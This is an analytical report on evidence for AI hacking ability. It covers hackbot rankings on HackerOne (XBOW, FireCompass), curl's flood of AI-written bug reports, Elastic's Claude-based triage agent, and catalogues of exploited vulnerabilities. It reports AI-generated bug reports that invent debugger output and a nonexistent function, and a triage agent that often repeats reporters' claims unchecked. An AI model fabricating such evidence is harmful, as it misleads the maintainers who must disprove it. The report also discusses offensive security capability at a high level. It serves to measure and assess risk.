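XBOW rose through the rankings in less than a year. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, a HackerOne post from February 2025, Prins quotes the company as saying it had reached 11th place in the US with 65 reports since September, 20 of them critical. "Hackbot" is HackerOne's name for an AI-powered hacking assistant or agent.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company chose its targets. Language models and people read the programmes' rules to work out which systems XBOW could test. This didn't always work, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. Software then scored each website for its likely return, using signs such as whether it had login forms, how many pages the system could reach, what technology it ran on and whether a firewall protected it. The software also compared pages' text and screenshots to group near-identical sites, so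 that XBOW didn't waste effort on copies.

When XBOW found a possible flaw, a separate "validator" checked it. For cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the validator opened the page in an automated browser and checked whether the injected code had run. Some validators used a language model and others were ordinary programs. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW argues for checks that don't rely on a language model's judgment.

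XBOW describes its system as fully autonomous, but its record on HackerOne reflects the work of both the system and a team of specialists. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reports that staff selected targets and could supply login details. If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers might adjust the system. XBOW's security team also reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne required. Founder Oege de Moor put the false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. XBOW hasn't published how many findings its reviewers rejected or how long they spent on reviews.

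### What happened to XBOW's reports

XBOW says it submitted nearly 1,060 vulnerabilities. The statuses it published add up to 1,044.

| Status | Reports | Share of 1,044 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12.5% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29.0% |
| New | 33 | 3.2% |
| Pending | 125 | 12.0% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 19.9% |
| Informative | 209 | 20.0% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% |

Programmes accepted 12.5% of XBOW's reports if only resolved reports count as accepted, and 41.5% (433 reports) if triaged reports count too. Both figures may understate XBOW's success because they include 158 reports that had no verdict yet. Counting both resolved and triaged reports, programmes had accepted 49% of the 886 reports with a verdict.

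Duplicates should also count when judging whether XBOW could find real flaws, since an attacker can still use a working flaw that someone else has reported. Including them brings the share to 72% of the decided reports. That is probably near the upper end of the plausible range, because a report can duplicate an invalid one. However, some reports marked informative described real flaws in categories that the programme had excluded. XBOW stated that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which is wrong by its own figures.

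XBOW reports that over 90 days programme owners classified its submissions as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. The total is 885, more than twice the number of accepted reports in XBOW's whole record. At least 452 of the rated reports had therefore not been accepted, so the 54 rated critical may not all be confirmed critical flaws.

Other accounts give different totals. The 65 reports cited in Prins's post are from several months earlier. NYU credits XBOW with 285 vulnerabilities, a figure that doesn't match the count for any status in the company's list and may come from a different date or counting method. XBOW's post also mentions "thousands of validated vulnerabilities", which can't refer only to its 1,060 HackerOne submissions.

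### What the rank measures

XBOW's rank depended heavily on the number of reports it submitted. It had 885 reports rated in 90 days, or about ten a day. Under HackerOne's current rules, 433 accepted reports would earn 3,031 points before any points for bounties, about as many as 53 reports that each earned a top bounty. CyberScoop reports that XBOW scored an average of around 17, apparently on the 50-point Impact scale, so most of its bounties were probably below the average for the programme that paid them. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in business impact.

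Being first matters more in bug bounties than in attacks, because the first person to report a flaw gets most of the credit. An AI agent that runs all night can report a flaw before a better hacker who starts in the morning.

The choice of programme also affects the score. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of pwnkit, another AI hacking tool, examined the rules of 590 programmes. About half paid no bounties. Automated text matching suggested that 22% banned automation, 34% discouraged or limited it, 44% didn't mention it and only two programmes explicitly allowed it. An AI agent that follows the rules therefore competes on a different set of targets from a person working by hand.

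A high rank can also help a reporter keep it, because high-ranked reporters are more likely to be invited to private programmes, where fewer people compete. Some public programmes admit only reporters with a good record. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) sets a minimum Signal of 1.0. A reporter whose reports are all either valid or "not applicable" meets that minimum if at least half are valid.

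Ranks from different tables or platforms aren't comparable. HackerOne's country tables include only people who chose to appear in them. The *Points Guide* for HackenProof, another platform, gives 10 points for a resolved low-severity report and 100 for a critical one, then adds a score for bounties. HackerOne gives 7 base points for either, so someone who reports many minor flaws would do relatively better there.

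#### Web flaws and the ban on going further

Most of the early hackbot successes were cross-site scripting (XSS) bugs. Williams writes in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that HackerOne received more than 1,100 hackbot submissions in the period covered by its 2025 report. Nearly half were valid, and 78% of the valid ones were XSS. XBOW alone had sent nearly 1,060 reports by June 2025, so these platform-wide figures may mostly describe one company's tool.

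XSS suits automation because a program can easily test whether the injected code ran. A flaw in business logic, such as a refund process that pays the same customer twice, is harder to check because the tester has to know what the process is supposed to do. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, still considered AI weaker on business logic in November 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*).

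Bug-bounty records also contain little about moving through a network, stealing files or staying hidden, because the rules limit how far hunters can go. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* forbids them to exploit a flaw further than necessary to show its impact, and gives copying a whole database as an example of going too far. It also forbids tricking employees without explicit permission, using login details that the programme hasn't approved, and altering production data.

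Even the first step of an attack, choosing a target, is different for a spy. XBOW could pick promising websites from hundreds of thousands, but a spy who wants one firm's design files can't switch to an easier firm. XBOW's record is more relevant to opportunistic criminals, such as the attacker in the AWS case, who moved on whenever a target was well defended. It is quite strong evidence of AI's hacking ability in such attacks, because XBOW found flaws in hundreds of cases without inside knowledge of the systems, whereas the searches of curl and Linux relied on source code.

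### Entrants since XBOW

XBOW went on to rank first worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, then announced that the company would stop pursuing rank and focus on testing customers' software before release, but would keep using HackerOne to try out experimental features. Cost may have contributed, since de Moor had told CyberScoop that XBOW's bounties didn't cover its running costs. A lower rank after August 2025 therefore isn't evidence that the system got worse.

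Other companies soon claimed similar results. HACKBOX's *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026) announces that its AI product took first place in HackerOne's "monthly overall rankings" for the last quarter of 2025. The announcement doesn't give the number of reports or the acceptance rate, so it adds almost no evidence about capability.

FireCompass' *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) is more useful because it also reports the agents' failures. The company's agents came third on HackerOne's US table for April to June 2026. They submitted 150 reports, of which programmes accepted 19 and marked 58 as duplicates. Under HackerOne's rules, the duplicates could have added up to 116 points, close to the 133 that the accepted reports earned before bounties.

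Third place was also less impressive than it sounds in the headline. According to EC-Council (2026), an investor in FireCompass, the ranking was among US business researchers, a smaller field than the one XBOW had entered a year earlier. FireCompass also ranked second, ahead of XBOW, for points from serious flaws, but that table covered only the current quarter, which had run for at most 17 days when the company recorded its position on 17 July.

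FireCompass's 19 accepted reports support a narrow claim about cost, but not its chief executive's conclusion that attackers with a very small investment can be as powerful as the world's top hackers. The company spent $5,000 a month for three months, a total of $15,000, or about $790 per accepted report. If all the duplicates were real, as the company says, the cost was about $195 per real flaw. The budget covered computing and human oversight but apparently not the development of the agents.

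PentesterLab (2026) describes a third case, a hackbot that researchers Joseph Thacker and JD spent five months building. It found 126 reported vulnerabilities, 88 of them rated high or critical.

| | XBOW, to June 2025 | FireCompass, April to June 2026 | Thacker and JD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,044 | 150 | 126 |
| Accepted | 433 (41%) | 19 (13%) | Up to 77 (61%), including some still in triage |
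| Duplicates | 208 (20%) | 58 (39%) | 35 (28%) |

The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* reports, citing HackerOne, that roughly a quarter of the 46,947 submissions in March 2026 were valid. FireCompass reached the top three with an acceptance rate that was probably below the platform's average. The two researchers had much higher acceptance rates, but no headline mentioned their rank.

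Their result depended heavily on the engineering around the model. At one point the hackbot used 80% of its tokens (the units of text a model processes) trying to log in to websites. The researchers set up a physical computer to keep it logged in, and the hackbot then began finding access-control flaws, such as pages that show one customer another customer's records. These are harder to recognise than XSS, so the types of flaw hackbots found in 2025 are a poor guide to what they can find now.

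About 80% of the hackbot's raw findings were false. A second agent, which tried to disprove each finding, reduced the share to about 60%. If that rate held for the whole project and the accepted and duplicate reports were all real, about 280 findings would have passed the second agent, 168 of them false. Only 14 of the final reports were rejected, so people or software must have removed around 150 other false findings, and the published success rate does not reflect that work.

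### New rules and separate tables

Later in 2025, HackerOne split its rankings into separate tables for individuals and "AI-powered collectives", after complaints that one person couldn't fairly compete with a company. It announced the change in *Hacking in the Age of AI*. Under its 2026 *Researcher Business Accounts*, each company has one profile, one reputation and one entry in the rankings, with a label to show that it is a business.

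These tables separate companies from individuals, regardless of whether they use AI. HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* exempts individuals who collaborate or who only use a company to receive their own rewards. Thacker and JD's project might therefore count as individual work, although an AI agent did much of the searching. According to Williams, more than two thirds of the researchers in HackerOne's 2025 survey used AI or automation, so the individual table can't serve as a human baseline.

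HackerOne still requires a person to investigate and confirm a hackbot's findings before submission. Under rules revised in May 2026, someone who sends large numbers of poor or unverified reports gets a final warning, then a 12-month ban and then a permanent one. These penalties should make AI entrants filter their findings more carefully, which would raise their acceptance rates even if their models didn't improve.

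*Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that submissions in the third quarter of 2026 were 130% higher than a year earlier. HackerOne's AI agents now process close to half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates, and informative or not applicable reports. HackerOne says the agents are at least as accurate as its analysts on these simpler verdicts, and a person reviews any closure that the reporter comments on. Even so, a hackbot's record of rejections in late 2026 partly reflects another AI system's judgement, more so than when XBOW topped the table.

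### Data that would make a rank useful

Comparing AI agents would require publishing every report each agent submitted in a fixed period, with each report's verdict after the same waiting period. Ninety days would be long enough for many reports, though slow programmes would leave some without a verdict. Duplicates should be counted separately and split by whether the original report was valid. Severity ratings should cover only accepted reports.

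Estimating the risk from attackers also requires knowing how many targets the agent tested without finding a flaw. An agent that finds 50 flaws across 100 websites is far more dangerous to any one company than one that finds 50 across 10,000, but both could have the same rank.

Cost per valid find should include people's time. If FireCompass's budget left out 100 hours of an engineer's work at $100 an hour, adding them would raise the cost per accepted report from about $790 to $1,320. Recording human hours would also help show how much of the result came from the agent. The count should include time spent choosing targets, keeping the agent logged in and discarding false findings, as well as the final review.

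AI developers can use bug-bounty results to assess a particular model only if they know which model did the work. FireCompass says it combined several leading models with small ones of its own, but its announcement doesn't name them, so developers can't use its 19 accepted reports this way. The fairest comparison would give several agents and some human hunters the same programmes in the same months. HackerOne already holds the verdicts and dates for such a comparison, but only the entrants know their costs, their working hours and which targets they failed on.

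## False and low-quality AI bug reports

XBOW's staff reviewed every finding before they sent it to a company. Most people who search for bugs with an AI model have no such team, and many have sent the model's output to maintainers unchecked. Maintainers call the worst of these reports "slop". Rejected reports are useful evidence of what ordinary users get from AI, including users who know too little to notice when the model is wrong.

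The most detailed public record comes from curl, where Daniel Stenberg has published counts of valid and invalid reports for years.

### Curl's paid bounties, 2019 to 2026

Curl began paying for security reports through HackerOne in April 2019. *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024) counted 477 reports up to October 2024. The security team had confirmed 73 (15%) as vulnerabilities and classed 92 (19%) as ordinary bugs. Another 311 (65%) were neither. Stenberg didn't consider the number of bad reports a serious problem, because the team could dismiss most of them within minutes. He worried more about long, plausible reports that took hours to disprove.

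Language models made that kind of report easy to write. In May 2025 somebody claimed to have found a new exploit in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages, and attached what looked like output from a debugger. Stenberg later told a conference that the debugger session was fake and that the function at the centre of the report didn't exist in curl (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

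By July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions to curl were AI slop and only about 5% had turned out to be vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). Three or four members of the seven-person team reviewed each report, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for as long as three hours. A single report could therefore take 1.5 to 12 hours of work, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

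Curl ended its bug bounties on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026) explained the decision in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. In earlier years, more than 15% of submissions had proved to be vulnerabilities, but the share had been below 5% since the start of 2025. He blamed AI slop, a decline in reports that weren't obviously AI-written, and reporters who argued hard for their own finding but rarely helped to fix anything. He also suspected that the money attracted many of these reporters. Curl offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, which he thought was why so many people labelled their reports critical.

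Curl was also affected more than similar projects. HackerOne compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. The 5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI users' bug reports were correct across open-source software in general.

### The change in spring 2026

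Fewer reports arrived in the first days after the bounty closed, but curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, couldn't say which change was responsible. Some slop had already reached the new inbox. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without a bounty, and the reports were very different. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reported that 15–16% were confirmed and that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Almost all the reporters had used AI to some degree.

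When someone asked what curl had done to cause this, Stenberg replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The team had in fact stopped paying bounties a month earlier, which probably put off some of the worst reporters. Better tools still seem the likelier main cause, because maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend, and they are unlikely to have all just dropped a bounty. But he called this poll unscientific, and maintainers who hadn't noticed any change had less reason to answer it.

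Curl had also begun to receive good AI-assisted reports before the bounty ended. In one week of December 2025, two of its six new reports were slop, but AI tools had helped find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*.

The volume kept growing. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that curl received 18 reports in one day in May, as many as it used to receive in two months. The exhausted team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, so a monthly chart of curl's reports would drop to zero that month for reasons unrelated to AI. In the autumn, Stenberg wrote that slop had been practically gone since spring and that the problem was now the large number of good reports.

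The confirmed share of reports has only returned to its old level, but the rejected reports have improved. About 43% of reports in 2026 described an ordinary bug, compared with 19% in the years up to October 2024. If the confirmed share stayed near 15%, the share that identified no bug fell from 65% to about 42%.

### Other programmes and the 334% figure

Other programmes' records are less encouraging than curl's. Only about a quarter of the reports HackerOne received in March 2026 were valid. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says the security company has paid for 1,343 (19%) of the 7,091 submissions it has received since December 2017. That figure is an eight-year average, so it doesn't show whether 2026 was better or worse. It could also understate the share of valid reports, because a company may not pay for every one.

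ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project to* (2026) quotes a statement from Google that it has paused its open-source bounty because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google was paying for reports and curl no longer was, which may explain part of the difference. Money can't explain all of it, because a member of another project said at Stenberg's talk that its security reports had risen by 600% although it had never offered a bounty.

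The most dramatic increase was at Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, where submissions more than quadrupled in three weeks of March 2026, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The original source, Bugcrowd's announcement of stricter rules, says its "queues" grew by more than 334%, not counting legitimate reports from hackers working in the traditional way. A later Bugcrowd post, *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, gives the month as March and attributes the growth almost entirely to low-quality submissions.

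A queue contains the reports that nobody has dealt with yet, so it can grow much faster than the number of submissions. Suppose that 1,000 reports are waiting, another 1,000 arrive each week, and the staff clear 1,000 a week. If weekly arrivals rise to 2,113 and the staff work at the same speed, then after three weeks the queue holds

1,000 + 3 × (2,113 − 1,000) = 4,339

This is an increase of 334%, although submissions only slightly more than doubled. The queue would grow even faster if bad reports took longer to check than ordinary ones. Bugcrowd's figure is good evidence that its staff were overwhelmed, but we can't calculate the number of false reports from it without knowing how long the queue was at the start and how many reports were cleared.

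Bugcrowd has since introduced identity checks, limits on how fast people can submit, and bans for accounts that send reports in bulk, according to its post on platform changes. It also lets researchers with a good record skip the queue. If the share of valid reports on Bugcrowd rises in 2027, these rules could be the reason.

### Why precision alone misleads

A project might receive 100 bug reports in one year, 15% of them real, and 400 the next year, only 5% of them real. Precision would fall by two thirds, but the project would learn of 20 real flaws instead of 15. The maintainers would still be much worse off. If each false report takes four hours to disprove, the time they spend on false reports would rise from 340 hours to 1,520, or from about 23 hours per real flaw to 76.

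Curl's record shows the same effect. The table combines the totals that Stenberg gave in October 2024 and January 2026 with his count of 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 as of mid-November.

| Period | Share of reports confirmed | Vulnerabilities confirmed | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 15% | 73 | 1.1 |
| October 2024 to January 2026 | Below 5% from the start of 2025 | 14 | 0.9 |
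| January to mid-November 2026 | 15–16% in April | 81 | 7.7 |

The last two periods overlap by a few weeks, and the 81 may include flaws that didn't come from outside reporters, but the differences are too large for these problems to explain. During the slop period, valid reports arrived almost as often as before, and precision collapsed mainly because people sent far more invalid ones. By April 2026 precision had returned to its old level, but curl was confirming about seven times as many vulnerabilities a month as it had before October 2024. Someone looking only at precision would conclude that AI had made bug hunters worse in 2025 and then had no effect in 2026.

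Precision can also be low when an expert does the searching. In June an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. Curl treated one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. That is a precision of 4.5%, about the same as in the slop period. However, most of the other 21 issues were real bugs or unclear documentation, and only a few were false.

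#### Severity

A count of valid reports is a poor measure of danger unless it includes severity. Curl's team had rated three of its first 73 confirmed vulnerabilities high and none critical. By October 2026, it had rated only one of that year's flaws high. Luna Tong, an Anthropic researcher, found that flaw with the company's own scanner. The sevenfold increase was therefore almost entirely in minor flaws. Stenberg complains that many of them depend on strange combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use.

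The boundary between a minor vulnerability and a bug can also change. Stenberg (2026) describes in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* how the curl team confirmed a vulnerability one Friday in April, then decided the same afternoon that it was "just a bug". Curl has since raised the threshold for its lowest severity level, which will lower the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities even if the reports stay the same.

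A change of procedure in October will also distort HackerOne's data. The curl project now asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub. If they use HackerOne instead, the team closes the report as "informative" and asks them to resubmit it on GitHub. A researcher who relied on HackerOne's verdicts would count real vulnerabilities as failures.

#### The number of reporters

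To learn what AI does for an ordinary user, we also need to know how many people sent the reports. In the invented example, suppose that 50 people sent the first year's 100 reports and 400 people sent one each in the second year. The average person found 0.3 real flaws in the first year and 0.05 in the second. Even the second average could mislead, because it doesn't show who found the flaws. If two experts had each found one of the 20 flaws and beginners had found the other 18, AI would be helping beginners. But if ten experts had found half of the flaws, the other 390 people would have found only ten between them.

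Before AI became common, a few people sent most of curl's paid bug reports. Harry Sintonen sent 25 of the first 69, and the top five of the 27 paid reporters sent 44. Stenberg says most reports now come from people who have never contacted the project, many of them using pseudonyms. He hasn't published a breakdown of the 2026 vulnerabilities by reporter, so it is hard to tell whether AI has made many beginners competent at finding bugs or a few experts much more productive.

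### How maintainers guess that AI wrote a report

Curl once added a question to its submission form asking reporters whether they had used AI. According to Brockmeier, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. Reporters still rarely name the tool or model they used, and Stenberg says the team doesn't care.

Maintainers therefore have to guess from the text. In his conference talk, Stenberg listed the signs he looks for: excessive politeness, perfect English, capital letters on every main word of the title, lists of three bullet points and far too much text. If he asks a question, he often gets an apology and a new explanation that reads as though the reporter had pasted it from a chatbot. In 2026 he added another sign, that separate people now send near-identical reports with the same fine detail.

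These signs can show that a model helped write a report, but they are much weaker evidence that the model found the flaw. A person who finds a bug by hand may ask a chatbot to improve their English. Someone else may find a bug with AI and describe it in two plain sentences, and the maintainer would then probably credit the person.

In 2025, guesses about which reports were AI-written also depended on the reports' quality. Stenberg estimated that about 20% of submissions were AI slop, but he suspected AI in many of the other bad reports too. "Slop" meant a report that was both AI-written and bad, so the 20% doesn't measure how often AI-assisted reports were right. Good reports written with AI may have passed as human work, which would have made AI look worse than it was.

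Stenberg believes that all of the hundreds of reports curl received in the few months before autumn 2026 involved AI to some extent. If he is right, there are no longer any human-only reports to compare them with. Curl's old figures are an imperfect substitute, because the code has changed and earlier bug hunters had already found many of the easier flaws.

Even a correct guess that someone used AI doesn't identify the model, so developers can't use most of these reports to assess their own.

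### What a false finding costs an attacker

People who send low-quality AI reports to a bounty programme have little reason to check them. A false report takes little effort to send, one that happens to be right could earn thousands of dollars, and a banned sender can open a new account. The share of false reports therefore depends on how carefully people check their reports as well as on the model's ability. Attackers gain nothing by persuading somebody that a fake exploit is real, so they have good reason to test their exploits.

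Someone with a test machine can easily discard false findings. Even if 95% of the findings were false, they would need to test only about 20 on average to find a real one.

This advantage disappears when the attacker can't practise on a copy. A company's private web application exists only on its own servers, so each trial is a live attack that may crash the service or alert somebody. Let *p* be the share of findings that work and *d* the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker noticed and shut out. If the attempts are independent and he never runs out of findings, the chance that he succeeds before he is shut out is

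p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With *d* at 10%, an attacker whose findings are right 5% of the time succeeds in about 34% of cases, and one whose findings are right 15% of the time succeeds in about 64%. When failures have no consequences, as when someone tests open-source software at home, *d* is zero and both eventually succeed. Precision therefore matters far more to someone attacking a guarded bank.

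False findings also waste the time of an attacker who can't build a reliable test. Checking whether a program crashed is easier than checking whether the crash could be useful to an attacker. Many of the people who sent low-quality AI reports to curl seem to have believed them, and a beginner with criminal aims could lose weeks in the same way. This is becoming less of an obstacle. Stenberg says that AI tools now often produce good demonstrations of a flaw, which used to be a difficult part of a bug hunter's job.

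A real flaw can also be of little use to an attacker. Even the high-severity flaw Tong found in curl is hard to exploit. The victim has to upload a file of about the right size to a server the attacker controls, and the attacker has to predict a pattern of memory use that differs between systems. Stenberg expects most attempts would only crash the program.

### Elastic's triage agent

Companies have begun using AI to check bug reports written with AI's help. Elastic, which makes search and security software, received more than 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so reading them all would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours.

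*Agents vs. agents* (Kakavas, 2026) describes the system that Elastic built in response. Anthropic's Claude summarises the reporter's claim, checks whether the product is working as designed, and assesses who could realistically carry out the attack and what they would gain. It then scores the severity and recommends a decision. A separate reviewer, also based on Claude, makes its own assessment before it reads the first analysis. If the claim seems worth testing, the system runs the reporter's steps against an isolated copy of Elastic's software. The process typically costs about $2 per report, and a person still makes the final decision.

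The agent agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 old reports. It may agree less often on new reports, because Elastic tuned the agent's rules on its full history of 3,317 reports, which appears to include the 764. Kakavas says that results on new reports are what matter, and Elastic was still collecting those results in August.

Agreement is also easy to achieve when most reports are bad. If people had accepted 25% of reports, an agent that rejected everything would agree with them 75% of the time. An earlier test on a sample of 300 reports gives a better idea of the errors. After five rounds of tuning, the agent's accuracy was 84% and its precision was 68%, which means that people had accepted about two thirds of the reports it wanted to accept. With 1,000 reports, of which 250 are valid, those two figures would imply

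- 170 valid reports accepted
- 80 valid reports rejected
- 80 invalid reports accepted
- 670 invalid reports rejected

On these assumptions, the agent would miss almost a third of the valid reports. Kakavas writes that the 15% of cases outside the agreement figure go straight to human experts, but the agent can't identify in advance which of its decisions a person would reverse. Its reviewer can flag doubtful cases, but those may not be the ones the agent gets wrong.

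Automated triage saves time but can distort evidence of AI hacking ability. Elastic gives its agent the historical acceptance rate for each type of flaw and tells it to demand more proof for types that people have usually rejected. This is sensible when reports stay much the same, but if a new model suddenly became good at finding a type of flaw that used to attract mostly low-quality reports, the agent would demand extra proof for the reports that showed the improvement. The agent made a similar mistake during tuning, when it rejected too many valid reports of cross-site scripting.

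Kakavas found that both people and AI are easily swayed by how a reporter describes a flaw, and early versions of the agent repeated the reporter's framing without checking it in over 30% of analyses. The human verdicts may also become less independent, because an engineer who reads the agent's analysis before deciding could be swayed in the same way. Future agreement between the two would then be weaker evidence that the agent is right. Elastic's agent also receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI has forwarded, so the comparison omits any valid report that HackerOne's AI wrongly stops.

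The reproduction tests are less open to these problems, because the reporter's steps either produce the claimed effect or they don't. Elastic confirmed about half of the findings it tried to reproduce. Many of the others failed because the reporter had tested an old version of the software, and some because the supposed flaw was normal behaviour under the reporter's settings. If a platform published the results of such tests alongside its verdicts, AI developers would have a measure of success that depends much less on how strict, tired or sceptical the person or model doing the triage is.

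## Records of exploited flaws and the time to first attack

Elastic's reproduction tests can show that a reported flaw works, but not that a criminal has ever used it. Evidence of use comes from catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). Their compilers gather signs of attack from investigations, decoy machines and public reports. Many claims that attackers now strike faster are also based on the dates of those signs.

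### How a flaw enters a catalogue

CISA lists a flaw within 24 hours of receiving reliable evidence of exploitation, provided the flaw has a CVE and a clear remedy, according to SC Media's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations*. Researchers, vendors and partners send in evidence, and CISA also pays for threat-intelligence services that report honeypot detections and malware sightings. Some of the evidence stays private. SecurityWeek noted that some listed flaws appear to have no public report of an attack, although CISA told the magazine that attackers had used all of them. Outsiders therefore can't always find out when an attack happened or what it achieved, even though they can look up when CISA listed the flaw.

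VulnCheck's catalogue has looser entry criteria. Its *Coverage Criteria* admit any flaw that somebody has publicly reported as exploited, or that the company's own "canaries" have detected being exploited, even if the flaw has no patch or CVE. The canaries are real machines running vulnerable software, set up to detect attacks. In May 2025 VulnCheck said its catalogue was 173% larger than CISA's and listed flaws 27 days earlier on average. The company was promoting its product, but other catalogues differ in size at least as much. GCVE's *KEV catalogs*, a comparison page, shows 62 entries for the EU's cybersecurity agency, 1,307 for the Shadowserver Foundation and 2,812 for a catalogue called Previdian.

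A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is weak evidence that nobody has attacked it. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's canaries detected attacks on 61 of the flaws the company newly listed, and that CISA had listed only 12 of those. Two of the flaws CISA hadn't listed were in Langflow, a program for building AI agents. Attackers used both to get into machines, where they collected passwords and access keys, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to move further into the network.

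The catalogues also depend on which organisations are looking for attacks. Garrity counts 79 organisations that were the first to report an attack on at least one of VulnCheck's new entries. Five of them (Patchstack, CrowdSec, Shadowserver, VulnCheck itself and Wordfence) supplied half of these first reports. Patchstack and Wordfence issue CVEs for WordPress plugins, which helps explain why a third of the new entries were in systems for managing websites. Shadowserver runs a worldwide network of honeypots, which is good at detecting criminals who attack every machine they can reach but may miss a spy who uses a flaw against only three ministries. Doubling the number of honeypots would probably increase the number of known exploited flaws even if attackers did nothing new.

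### 495 flaws or 141

VulnCheck added 495 entries to its list of exploited flaws in the first six months of 2026, or about 83 a month. Google counted 141 in the first eight months, or about 18 a month. Both companies have good information on attacks, so the difference needs explaining.

A large part of the difference comes from the age of the flaws. VulnCheck counts every flaw for which the first evidence of attack appeared in the half-year, however old. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that 148 of its 495 entries had been public for more than a year and 55 for more than four years. Google's 141 flaws were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. This fits Google's statement that about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been exploited, since 141 × 431 is about 60,800, close to the number of flaws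 published in those eight months.

A fairer comparison uses only the flaws in VulnCheck's list that were attacked within 31 days of publication, because nearly all of those must date from 2026. There were 191, or 32 a month. This is still almost twice Google's rate, even though it excludes flaws published in January and first attacked in April.

Different standards of evidence probably explain much of the remaining gap. Google Threat Intelligence Group based its review of zero-days in 2025 on its own research and on public reports it considered reliable, whereas VulnCheck accepts any public report. For example, VulnCheck listed 28 exploited flaws in AI products in six months, while Google had confirmed attacks on "only a handful" of the AI-related flaws it tracks, according to Help Net Security.

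Each exploited flaw adds one to both counts, whether attackers used it to break into one company's network or 10,000. Google found that exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, but the number of victims could have risen or fallen.

### How often attackers use AI-found flaws

Garrity compared VulnCheck's catalogue with a list of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, which he had compiled from his own record of CVEs credited to Anthropic and a similar record kept by the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of the flaws, or 1.3%. The rate is uncertain because there were so few cases, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 2.2%. The affected products included Windows, the Linux kernel, the ActiveMQ messaging program and BeyondTrust's remote-access software.

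Garrity compares the 1.3% with a 1.4% rate for all vulnerabilities and concludes that AI-found flaws aren't inherently more likely to be exploited. News reports repeated the comparison, but these two rates and Google's much lower figure all have different kinds of denominator.

| Rate | Exploited flaws counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, AI-found: 1.3% | 14 flaws credited to AI | The 1,061 flaws on the same list |
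| VulnCheck, all flaws: 1.4% | 495 flaws of any age, first known attack in January–June 2026 | CVEs published in January–June 2026 |
| Google, all flaws: 0.23% | 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in January–August 2026 | Flaws disclosed in January–August 2026 |

The numerator of the 1.4% figure includes flaws published years ago, but the denominator doesn't, so the figure isn't the share of any one group of flaws. Garrity reports that attackers used roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication. That is about 0.6% of the 34,904 CVEs Epoch AI counted for those months. VulnCheck also listed 156 flaws first attacked between 32 and 365 days after publication. Many of those date from 2025, but even if all of them had been published in the first half of 2026, the share would be only 1.0%.

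So the overall rate for recent flaws was between 0.6% and 1.0%, and the rate for AI-found flaws was 1.3%. Attackers may have used AI-found flaws slightly more often than others of the same age. The evidence is weak, because the interval for AI-found flaws extends down to 0.8% and Garrity doesn't break down the 1,061 AI-found flaws by date. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) places them all in the first half of the year, but if some are older, attackers had more time to exploit them.

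Attribution could bias the result in either direction. People investigate a flaw's history more closely once attackers have used it, so an exploited flaw may be more likely to be credited to AI. But many flaws that AI found without credit must be in the comparison group, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

#### Recent flaws have had less time

All of these rates will rise as the flaws get older. Of VulnCheck's 495 entries, 304 (61%) had their first known attack more than 31 days after publication. A flaw disclosed on 20 August had only 11 days to enter Google's count, and by Epoch AI's figures 39% of the CVEs from the first eight months of 2026 came out in July and August. Google's 0.23% is therefore a rate for largely very recent flaws.

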